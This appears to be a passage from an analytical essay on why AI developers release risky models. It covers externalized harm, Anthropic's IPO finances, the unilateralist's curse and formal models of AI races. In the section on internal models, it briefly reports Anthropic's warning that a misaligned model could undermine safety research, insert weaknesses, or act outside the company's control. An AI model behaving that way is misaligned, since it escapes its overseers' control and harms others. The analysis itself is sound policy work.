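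Cyber tests give a similar range. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. In 2025 it had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months.

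AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities and says it cannot be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Industry analysts at SemiAnalysis see a repeating cycle in which a leader makes an advance and pulls ahead until others work out how to copy it. On this view, the lag is long after a major advance and short just before the next, which an average does not show.

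Later cyber tests suggest the gap remained substantial. British and American government testers found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, but trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. When Epoch AI combined several cyber benchmarks in October 2026, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

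## Why a developer gains from release when others bear the harm

Even without race pressure, the fear that a competitor will release first, a company would have financial reasons to release a model that might do damage. It has already paid for the training run, it owes money for computing capacity, and customers will start paying as soon as they can use the model. Whether these reasons lead to harmful releases depends on how much of the damage the company itself has to pay for.

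### A worked example

External harm is damage from a model that falls on others and that its developer does not pay for. Suppose that releasing a model earns its developer $2 billion after running costs. Users gain a further $1 billion in value beyond what they pay. The release also causes $5 billion of expected harm, which is the average across possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The developer bears 10% of this harm through lawsuits, refunds and lost business, so the other $4.5 billion is external.

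Developer's gain = 2 − 0.5 = $1.5 billion

Society's gain = 2 + 1 − 5 = −$2 billion

A developer can profit from a release that leaves society worse off. Let π be what the developer earns, u the further benefit to users, H the expected harm and s the share of the harm that the developer bears. The developer gains from release if sH is less than π, and society gains if H is less than π + u.

In the example, the developer no longer profits from release once it bears 40% of the harm, because 40% of the $5 billion in harm equals the $2 billion it earns. A 40% share would deter this release but not every bad one. The table keeps the benefits fixed and varies the share.

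| Share of harm the developer bears | It releases if expected harm is below | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 billion | Bad releases with harm between $3 billion and $20 billion go ahead |
| 40% | $5 billion | Bad releases with harm between $3 billion and $5 billion go ahead |
| 67% | $3 billion | None |
| 100% | $2 billion | Good releases with harm between $2 billion and $3 billion do not happen |

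Full liability blocks some useful releases because the developer pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit. If the harm were $2.5 billion, release would make society $0.5 billion better off but the developer $0.5 billion worse off. The developer would release a model exactly when release benefits society if it paid a share π/(π + u) of the harm, where π is its profit and u is the benefit users keep. That share is two thirds here, but nobody knows it for a real model because nobody can measure u.

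A developer may also bear only a small share of the cost of a rare disaster, even if it is legally liable for all of it, because it cannot pay more than it has. A 1% chance of $500 billion in damage is an expected harm of $5 billion. If the developer could pay at most $50 billion, its expected bill would be $0.5 billion, or 10% of the expected harm. Insurance may not cover the rest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that the cost of a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps the whole industry, can cover.

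Other harms are too scattered for anyone to claim compensation for them. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026), Anthropic has acknowledged that regular use of its product could affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways that researchers do not yet fully understand. Someone who slowly loses a skill by relying on a chatbot is unlikely to trace the loss to one company, let alone sue it.

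### Revenue and fixed bills

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence of the commercial motive. The company charges mainly by use, so a model that customers cannot use brings in almost nothing directly. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion.

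Those figures come from the company's filings. The annual rates that the press reported in the summer are less certain. Anthropic's rate of $65 billion comes from an unnamed source, though third-quarter revenue is consistent with it. There are no published accounts to check OpenAI's rate of more than $40 billion against.

This revenue increasingly pays for the next model. Lorica (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO* that in early 2025 Anthropic earned about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, including training. Investors covered the rest, but by the second quarter of 2026 customers were paying for the research.

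New models seem to bring in most of a developer's revenue. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That is at least $9 billion in three months, whether the article means the second quarter or the third. But Anthropic would have lost less than this by holding the new models back, because many customers would have kept paying for the older ones. Nearly all of them might have done so if they had no rival to switch to. A monopolist even has a reason to wait, since a new model partly replaces sales of its old one.

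Fixed bills give a developer a motive to release that doesn't depend on rivals. It cannot recover the money it spent on training by keeping the model unreleased. Anthropic had about $70 billion of commitments due within 12 months, or roughly $190 million a day, much of which it had to pay whether or not it had anything new to sell. A large long-term contract therefore makes any later delay harder to afford.

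### Investors and the share listing

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion and that the company was worth around $2 trillion after trading began. That is about 29 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. At that price, investors are paying for future sales, many from models that do not exist yet. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the value of such companies depends on the continued spread of a technology that its own developers say could cause worldwide harm.

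The valuation can move quickly. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) cites a Reuters report that some unnamed investors had cut their estimate from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within about a week of learning some financial details. AI shares were falling generally at the time, and the first day of trading reversed the cut. Still, a manager who has seen the valuation fall by $500 billion and recover will probably consider how investors would react to a postponed launch.

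Money from investors can also make waiting easier. Anthropic received about $79 billion of the proceeds from its IPO, on top of the $132 billion in cash and short-term investments it held in June. Together these would cover about three years of its commitments at the coming year's level, though the commitments will grow. In a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over training and deployment and said the IPO strengthened the company's resolve.

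Anthropic's legal structure gives its managers some room to keep that promise. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders cannot force a release. The commentator thezvi points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The decision to release therefore rests mostly with the founders.

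The shares rose more than 34% on their first day, which gives no sign that investors expected the public-benefit duty to cost them much. Axios had suggested that some investors would discount the shares because of it.

### Customer habit, recruitment and prestige

Release also creates habits that lead to later sales. Anthropic described individual users to investors as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home ask for it at work. This helps explain why the company pays for free access to its models. Spending then grows inside companies. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that for every $100 customers spent on Claude a year earlier, they now spend about $900, even counting those who cut back or left.

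Developers also learn things from customers' use of a model that they cannot easily learn from their own tests, such as which tasks people will pay for and where the model fails. This information helps them improve the next model. It is the least visible commercial motive for release, because financial accounts do not show what the information is worth.

Ganguli and colleagues also expected prestige and recruitment to matter. Recruitment is important to Anthropic, whose headcount grew by about 170% in a year to about 5,300, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It earned $6.6 million for each employee over that year. A popular product probably helped it recruit, but high pay and rising share values no doubt helped too, and there is no good way to separate their effects. Prestige better explains why developers announce models than why they release them, as the wave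 of announcements after GPT-3 suggests.

### Belief in the benefits

Some developers want to release models because they think the models will do a great deal of good. Amodei has described losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and argues that AI could speed up medical progress. If he is right, delay also harms people, and anyone deciding whether to release a model should consider them as well as the people the model harms.

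A developer that gave everyone's gains and losses the same weight as its own would have no conflict of interest, but it could still misjudge the harm. In the worked example, it would withhold the model if it correctly estimated the expected harm at $5 billion. If it estimated $2 billion instead, it would expect a net benefit of $1 billion and release the model. A company that needs the revenue also has a reason to believe low estimates of harm.

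A developer can believe in AI's benefits without thinking AI is safe. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. He wrote in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well.

### What society gains by waiting

Part of the harm is uncertain only because nobody has had time to study it. Suppose the model in the example is equally likely to be harmless or to cause $10 billion of damage. The expected harm is still $5 billion, so immediate release costs society $2 billion on average. If a year of study would show which is true, society could wait and release the model only if it is harmless. Waiting would then give a 50% chance of gaining $3 billion, worth $1.5 billion on average, minus the cost of a year's delay.

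The developer that bears 10% of the harm gains nothing from the same year of study. It earns $2 billion if the model is harmless, and still keeps $1 billion if the model is harmful, after paying $1 billion for its share of the harm. It would release the model in either case, so the study could not change its decision and would only delay the profit. If the developer bore 40% of the harm, it would earn nothing on average by releasing immediately and $1 billion on average by waiting, before the cost of delay, so it would have a reason to study the model first.

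*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies this problem for a whole economy. In its model, businesses in many sectors can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may be dangerous. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have switched cannot go back. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer.

A simple version of this learning shows how slow it can be. Let p be the initial probability that the technology is dangerous, and suppose a dangerous technology causes a disaster at rate r per year. After t years without one, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen to

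p e^(−rt) ÷ (1 − p + p e^(−rt))

With p at 50% and r at 0.2, this is about 27% after five years and 12% after ten.

Acemoglu and Lensman found that society should adopt a potentially harmful technology gradually at first, then faster as confidence grows. If the damage is proportional to the technology's productivity gains, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose if something goes wrong. Businesses that do not bear all the damage adopt it too quickly.

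Their main result assumes that society learns about harms just as time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that people may learn about harms mainly by using AI. If so, they learn little by waiting, and earlier adoption is usually better because they discover problems sooner. The case for early adoption is stronger if people can stop using the technology once they find a problem.

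In the worked example, suppose that only use reveals whether the model is harmful, and the developer first releases it to a tenth of its customers. If harm is proportional to use, the trial costs society $0.2 billion on average but allows a full release if the model proves harmless, for an overall average gain of $1.3 billion before the cost of delay. But if a harmful model causes the full $10 billion of damage however few people have it, the same trial leads to an average loss of $3.2 billion. Early limited release therefore works well for finding bugs that a company can fix, but it is a bad way to find out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic.

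AI has harms of both kinds. Anthropic warns that it may discover some capabilities only after deployment, which supports Gans's argument. But Acemoglu and Lensman's case for waiting is much stronger for open-weight models, because a developer cannot withdraw them after a small trial.

Even when a release is limited, the timing that suits the developer differs from what is best for society. The developer pays for a careful trial, but everyone else, including other companies, can use what it learns about the harm. So it has too little reason to run the trial slowly or publish the results. If it had to bear all the harm from early mistakes, it could instead become too cautious, because others would share the benefit of the lessons.

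### Market forces that favour caution

A developer that releases a harmful model can lose customers, investors and staff. In the example, these losses would have to average another $1.5 billion to deter the developer from releasing the model. If there were a 5% chance of a serious incident, the incident would have to cost the company $30 billion. That is only 1.5% of Anthropic's market value after its listing, so in theory concern for reputation could be enough to deter a release.

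Losing a few large customers would also be costly. Five of them provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) notes that many customers have no long-term contract and can leave at any time. A bank or a software company will avoid a model that leaks its data or damages its code, but it has less reason to drop a model that helped a stranger attack somebody else.

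A developer can also lose customers by being cautious. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using them, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Courts have disagreed about the designation. Anthropic warns that the dispute could harm its reputation and cause other customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere.

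Lawsuits are a less certain pressure. A coalition of advocacy organisations has sued Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. A company that cannot insure against a legal risk would normally take fewer chances. But as the $500 billion example showed, the share of the damage that a company could pay for shrinks as the harm grows.

Staff have more influence than most outsiders because they know about problems early and are hard to replace. With revenue of $6.6 million per employee, a developer could lose more money from a research team leaving than from many fines. But employees who own shares also gain from successful releases, and those who leave may start another developer, as several former OpenAI employees did with Anthropic.

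These market forces work best when harm appears quickly, people can trace it to one company, and it falls on customers who can leave. They may then be enough to make a developer test for longer or fix a fault before launch. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic delayed training a new model over security concerns, although this doesn't show which motive was decisive. Market forces are much weaker for slow effects on society, attacks on people who never bought the product, and disasters that cause more damage than the company is worth.

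### Models used only inside the company

A developer can profit from a model it never sells. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the company's models also do a growing share of its research. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the business plan is to have AI systems help build better ones, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Faster and cheaper research would be very valuable even without rivals.

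Some of the harm from internal use falls on the developer, which gives it a reason to be careful. Anthropic told investors that a model with the wrong aims could undermine the company's safety research, add weaknesses to the company's systems or pass faults to later models. It said such a model could also act outside the company's control and harm others. Anthropic warned separately that using AI to speed up its research may increase its models' capabilities faster than it can develop safety measures.

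The market forces above mostly do not apply in this case. Customers cannot refuse a model they do not know about, and investors may see only that research is going faster. Employees are often the only people in a position to object.

The example also changes, because no outside users share in the benefit. If internal use is worth $2 billion to the developer and causes $5 billion of expected harm, society loses $3 billion instead of $2 billion. Making the developer bear all the harm would then stop only uses whose harm exceeds their benefit, unless the research later benefits people in ways that the developer cannot charge for.

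Keeping a model inside the company at first can be sensible, since staff may find faults before the public encounters them. But the company no longer needs to launch the model publicly to start earning a return on it. Postponing a launch is therefore weak evidence that a developer has given up much for safety, unless it has also limited its own use of the model.

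## Whether more developers make release less safe

When several developers can each release a similar model, having more of them can increase the danger in two ways. First, more developers could make the same mistake, even if all are cautious and none is trying to beat the others. Second, they may feel pressure to race each other and so spend less on safety. Better testing would reduce the mistakes, but it wouldn't by itself slow a race.

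### More chances to make the same mistake

Suppose n developers have each trained a model with the same dangerous capability, and releasing any one of these models would do the damage. Each developer independently misjudges its model as safe with probability p. They all hold back with probability (1 − p)^n, so

probability that someone releases = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 5%, the chance that at least one developer makes this mistake is 23% with five developers, 46% with 12 and 79% with 30. About five developers were near the frontier in mid-2025, and 12 had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. Thirty is slightly more than the number near the frontier towards 2030 in the highest scenario. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how often developers make this mistake.

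*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this effect the unilateralist's curse. In the paper's model, several people each estimate the value of an action and go ahead if their estimate is positive. The estimates contain random errors but are right on average. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is about 50% with four people and 87% with 12. Nobody has to be selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and it took only one landowner who thought that a few could do little harm.

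Commercial developers are likely to do worse than the well-meaning people in this model. A developer that bears only part of the harm may release an AI model even when it estimates a small net loss to society. With five people and a true value of −1, the chance that at least one of them wrongly releases is 58% if each requires a positive estimate, and 84% if each accepts an estimate as low as −0.5.

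The formula assumes that developers make mistakes independently, which is doubtful. They hire each other's staff, read the same research and use similar tests, so if one misses a danger, the others may miss it too. The table compares three cases in which each developer still has a 5% chance of error. In the middle column, half of that chance comes from a mistake common to all the developers.

| Developers | Independent mistakes | Half shared | Fully shared |
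|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 12 | 46% | 29% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 55% | 5% |

Shared mistakes weaken the effect of number a good deal, but only complete overlap removes it.

Developers also differ in how careful they are. If four developers each have a 1% chance of error and a fifth has a 20% chance, the probability that someone releases is again 23%. Removing one of the careful developers lowers it only to 22%, while removing the careless one lowers it to 4%. We therefore learn little about this risk from the number of developers unless we also know something about the least careful of them.

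The formula also assumes that one release is enough to do the damage. That fits an open-weight model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but not harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. If five developers share a fixed number of customers equally, harmful mistakes happen more often than with a single developer, but each reaches only a fifth of the customers, so the expected harm is the same.

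The number of developers with a given dangerous capability also rises over time. Followers reach the leaders' current level roughly four to ten months later, so ten developers may soon have a capability that only two have today. If the two leaders decide that their models are too dangerous to release, eight more developers will each decide for themselves whether to release theirs within a year or so.

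### Caution in proportion to the number

Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could demand stronger evidence as the group gets larger. In a version of the model where good and bad actions are equally common, each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only if it is above 1. They could also hold a majority vote, so that the middle opinion decides instead of the most optimistic one. In 1974 American biologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together, and they kept to this until the Asilomar conference produced guidelines the following year.

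Bostrom and colleagues raised a historical objection to their own proposal. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied majority opinion. Daniel Ellsberg probably wouldn't have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, if he had first imagined a vote among his colleagues with the same security clearance. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, takes this concession as a reason to reject the whole proposal. Bostrom and colleagues answered the objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have done good in the past because other forces, such as deference to the Church, discouraged it too strongly.

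The same arithmetic can also favour having more developers. If a model is beneficial and each of five independent developers has a 20% chance of wrongly withholding it, all five will withhold it only about once in 3,000 times. More developers are therefore an advantage when mistakes are easy to reverse and excessive caution is the main worry, but a disadvantage when a single release can do lasting damage.

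### A simple contest

A small invented example shows how race pressure works. Each of n firms puts a share x of its budget into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of winning the race is proportional to x, and if it wins, it avoids a disaster with probability 1 − x. Firms value only a safe win of their own, so a firm's expected payoff is

(x ÷ the sum of all firms' x) × (1 − x)

If two firms each put 10% into speed, each has a 45% chance of a safe win. But one of them can raise its share to 23%, which lifts its own chance to 54% and cuts its rival's to 27%. The rival has the same temptation. They stop adjusting when neither can gain by changing its own share, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Setting the derivative of the payoff to zero and giving all firms the same x produces

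x = (n − 1) ÷ (2n − 1)

The winner causes a disaster with probability x, so x is also the overall risk of disaster. With two firms, that risk is 33%. Each firm's chance of winning safely is also 33%, down from 45% when both took a 10% risk, so both would have been better off staying at 10%.

Firms in this example don't care whether a rival succeeds safely or destroys everything. The right-hand column of the table shows what happens if each firm instead values a rival's safe success half as much as its own.

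| Firms | Risk if only a firm's own win counts | Risk if a rival's safe win counts half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 20% |
| 3 | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 29% |
| 12 | 48% | 31% |
| Very many | nearly 50% | nearly 33% |

Most of the rise in danger comes with the first rival. A firm on its own would spend almost nothing on speed, because speed's only use in this contest is to beat others. Each further rival adds less danger than the one before. The firms' hostility to one another matters at least as much as their number, since even a very large group of half-hostile firms is no more dangerous than two fully hostile ones.

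These percentages follow from the assumption that each extra 1% of the budget spent on speed adds one percentage point of risk, and they are not estimates for AI.

### Number, hostility and information

The best-known published model of a race to build powerful AI is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI and avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. When μ is large, capability decides the race and a team gains little by lowering its safety. Hostility between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind a rival winning safely, to 1, where it considers that as bad as a disaster.

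If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the risk of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

In the model, the number of teams and the hostility between them matter only as a product, so halving hostility cancels the effect of doubling the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper that extends this model, suggests that hostility might be low because coming first brings only a small advantage, or because firms care about the wider economy, which a disaster would threaten.

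The formulas are different when teams know more. The table gives the risk they imply for two and five teams, with hostility at 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take large risks, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among fewer teams.

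Surprisingly, the model is safest when teams don't know their position in the race. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know its position has less to gain from cutting safety. This result is hard to apply to today's developers, who learn a great deal about each other from public benchmarks. Each team in the model also chooses its safety level only once, but real developers can respond when a rival slows down or speeds up, which can make information about rivals useful.

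In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep advancing their technology until they choose to stop for good. Each advance may cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see at once when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but they still stop at a definite point, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. The argument for this upper limit also works with more than two firms. If news of a stop travels very slowly, the firms may race until disaster is certain.

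*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), lets two firms pause and resume while safety research catches up. If the risk is low enough, the firms always race because they have little reason to give up profit. At high risk, restraint is stable but racing flat out no longer is. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide the capabilities of models they haven't released. Neither model covers the effect of adding a sixth developer, but both suggest that what developers can see of one another may matter more than how many there are.

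### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of coming first, and safety, which makes disaster less likely but slows the firm down. In the model, if more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed, and the risk of disaster when AGI arrives goes up.

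There is also a critical number of firms above which they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda's explanation that a firm would suffer from a disaster whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

In a made-up example, six firms race to build AGI. A safe win is worth 5 to the winner, but in a disaster every firm loses 10, including any that dropped out. With all six racing, the risk of disaster is 40%, so even the firm that reaches AGI can expect only 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10, or −1. Each firm has a one-in-six chance of winning, so by racing it can expect 0.6 × 5 ÷ 6 − 0.4 × 10, or −3.5. If it leaves and the other five still create a 39% risk, it can expect −3.9. Leaving would be better only if it cut the risk below 35%. One departure might do that in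 a race between two firms, but it is much less likely to in a race between six.

This is one reason a company's leaders might sincerely warn that AI could be catastrophic, build it anyway, and ask for rules that bind everyone. But a company that only wanted to keep out competitors could say the same things, so this behaviour doesn't prove the model is right. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result for two firms competing for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which firms rush ahead at an expected loss.

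Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number of firms, extra resources can lower the risk because firms spend some of them on safety. A limit on computing power could then raise the risk by making firms cut safety along with speed. Above the critical number, extra resources raise the risk. Nobody knows whether the present five or so frontier developers are above or below that number, since it depends on how much they value achieving AGI and avoiding a disaster.

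The model also gives a firm a reason to slow down alone. If it can convince its rivals that it will move more cautiously, they should slow down too, and all of them may gain. The promise has to be believable, because a rival that expects the firm to speed up again has no reason to slow down.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about one developer slowing down alone. In his model, each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A small amount of restraint by one developer makes its rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is more than n(n − 2) times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins, where n is the number of developers. Otherwise the rivals speed up. With two developers the condition is always met, but with three the prize must be more than three times as large, and with five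 more than 15 times. In this model, having more developers makes it harder for any one of them to slow the others by slowing down itself.

Gan also calculates the risk of catastrophe for different numbers of developers. It is 53% with two, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. These are calculations from a scenario, not forecasts. He took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that his model would produce that figure for three developers. The risk levels off at 81% because developers are by then using 95% of their computing power for capability, the most the model allows.

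In Gan's figures for three developers, the risk depends heavily on the prize. If arriving early mattered half as much for winning, the risk would be 49%, lower than with two developers and no such change. If it didn't matter at all, the risk would be 12%. A single rule that set everyone's speed to suit the group would bring it to 6%. Gan attributed 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule to the prize when he removed the prize first, but only 39% when he first made each developer count all the harm its own speed caused. The prize and the uncounted harm multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them.

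Gan also assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays constant as developers join, so a newcomer changes only the incentives. If each newcomer instead adds its own hazard, individual developers may slow down as their number grows. Total risk still rises in his calculations for up to five developers, because more of them are doing something dangerous.

### Models in which developers copy success

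*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who race in pairs and tend to imitate whoever does well, rather than calculating their best strategy. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and others start out safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers work s times as fast and avoid the cost of safety, but they risk a setback that wipes out their gains. The probability of this setback is p for a developer that always cuts corners.

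When one large prize is close, the outcome depends on p, the risk a developer runs by cutting corners, and s, how many times as fast cutting corners makes it. Developers as a group do better if they are all safe when p is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, everyone would gain if all developers were safe, but imitation leads to recklessness. Above 78%, the risk to themselves is great enough that developers behave safely without a regulator. If the prize is far away, income from ordinary products matters more, and safe behaviour usually spreads more easily.

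Han and colleagues report that the results hold when more than two teams compete, and that the main change is at the upper limit. So in this model, the number of teams matters less than how soon the prize will come and how risky it is to cut corners.

Below the lower limit, the paper concludes that unsafe development is best and that regulation would hold back useful innovation. But this counts only developers' benefits and losses. Even in the version with shared setbacks, only participants in the race share them. Counting harm to the public would strengthen the case for safety without changing what developers choose, so they would be too reckless over a wider range than 33% to 78%.

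### Testing race behaviour on people

Direct evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested 338 participants in a two-player game. In each round, players chose between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them 1.5 steps and paid more. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and unsafe moves made this more likely. For a player who always chose unsafe moves, the chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

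The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general attitude to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players copied each other. An opponent's unsafe move raised a player's odds of making an unsafe move in the next round by a factor of about 1.9. The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that being ahead made players safer if both had just played safe. That effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and only barely. The researchers didn't plan these comparisons in advance, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

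The game always had two players, so it can't show whether a third would make them more reckless. Older experiments on contests provide some indirect evidence that it would, because people often took more risks when they were unlikely to win, and adding competitors lowers each one's chance of winning. But Fernández Domingos and Han point out that the results of those experiments vary with the rules and with the players' past success. Individuals playing for modest sums are also in a very different position from the managers of a company with lawyers, investors and a safety team. In the game, the risk fell on the player who took it, whereas much of the harm from AI would fall on others.

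### The case for having more developers

Competition can make products safer if customers care about safety, because they can leave a careless developer only if they have another one to go to. Suppose that in the simple contest a firm's chance of winning is proportional to x × (1 − x), so that it needs both speed and safety to attract customers. The risk then falls from 33% to 25% with two firms, and from nearly 50% to nearly 33% with very many. Competition over quality makes the race safer for any given number of firms, but the risk still rises as the number grows.

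More firms could make the race safer only if a firm without rivals would be careless. That is quite possible, because a sole developer still has bills to pay and investors to satisfy, and it has less reason to worry about losing customers. The contest model leaves this out by assuming that a lone firm wants only to win safely.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that the market can't be relied on for safety, and gives the example of social media. Competition for users didn't prevent the spread of addictive content and recommendation systems that harm individuals and society. The example is useful because users didn't move to a safer product even though they were among those harmed.

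A second argument concerns the power of a sole developer, which could set prices, decide who gets access to the most capable models, and resist regulators who depend on its technology. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* examines when a temporary lead in technology turns into a lasting limit on a rival's ability to compete. A lead that rivals can close in six months gives the leader little lasting power, but a self-reinforcing lead could be permanent. The race models mostly leave out the danger of concentrated power. They judge outcomes by the probability of disaster, so a single careful monopolist looks ideal in them, however it uses its position. Critics of the proposals to slow AI development also argue, as Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge, that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

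Developers often argue that careful companies must stay ahead, or careless ones will take the lead. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, another forum essay, quotes an extreme version, in which a team that holds back loses to one that builds the system in secret. RAND modelled competition between countries and also found that the incentives favoured accelerating.

The simple contest can test this argument. Suppose a careless firm puts 50% of its budget into speed whatever anyone else does. If it is alone, the risk is 50%. If a careful firm enters and puts 10% into speed, it wins one time in six and the overall risk falls to 43%. The careful firm can win more often by spending more on speed, but that makes it less careful. The overall risk is lowest, at 41%, when the careful firm puts about 21% into speed. Spending more than that raises the risk again. If it spends 50%, it wins half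 the time and the risk is back to 50%.

The argument also depends on the careless firm not reacting. If that firm would have put only 30% into speed without a competitor, the careful firm's arrival raised the risk from 30% to at least 41%. A company that joins a race to make it safer will therefore succeed only if the others would have raced just as hard without it and it can stay competitive while remaining clearly more careful than they are. Its managers are badly placed to judge either condition, since both justify the business they are already in.

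### When the number matters most

The growth in the number of developers expected by 2030 may not add much race pressure. If the number near the frontier rises from five to eight, the risk in the simple contest goes from 44% to 47%. In Gan's main scenario, the risk already reaches its maximum with four developers. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where nobody knows anyone's capability, with μ and hostility both at 1, the same increase raises the risk from 80% to 88%. Mergers would have to leave only two or three developers to reduce race pressure by much, and with so few, the dangers of concentrated power become serious. Shrinking the prize for coming first, or making it easier for developers to see what the others are doing, looks more useful than removing one of five competitors.

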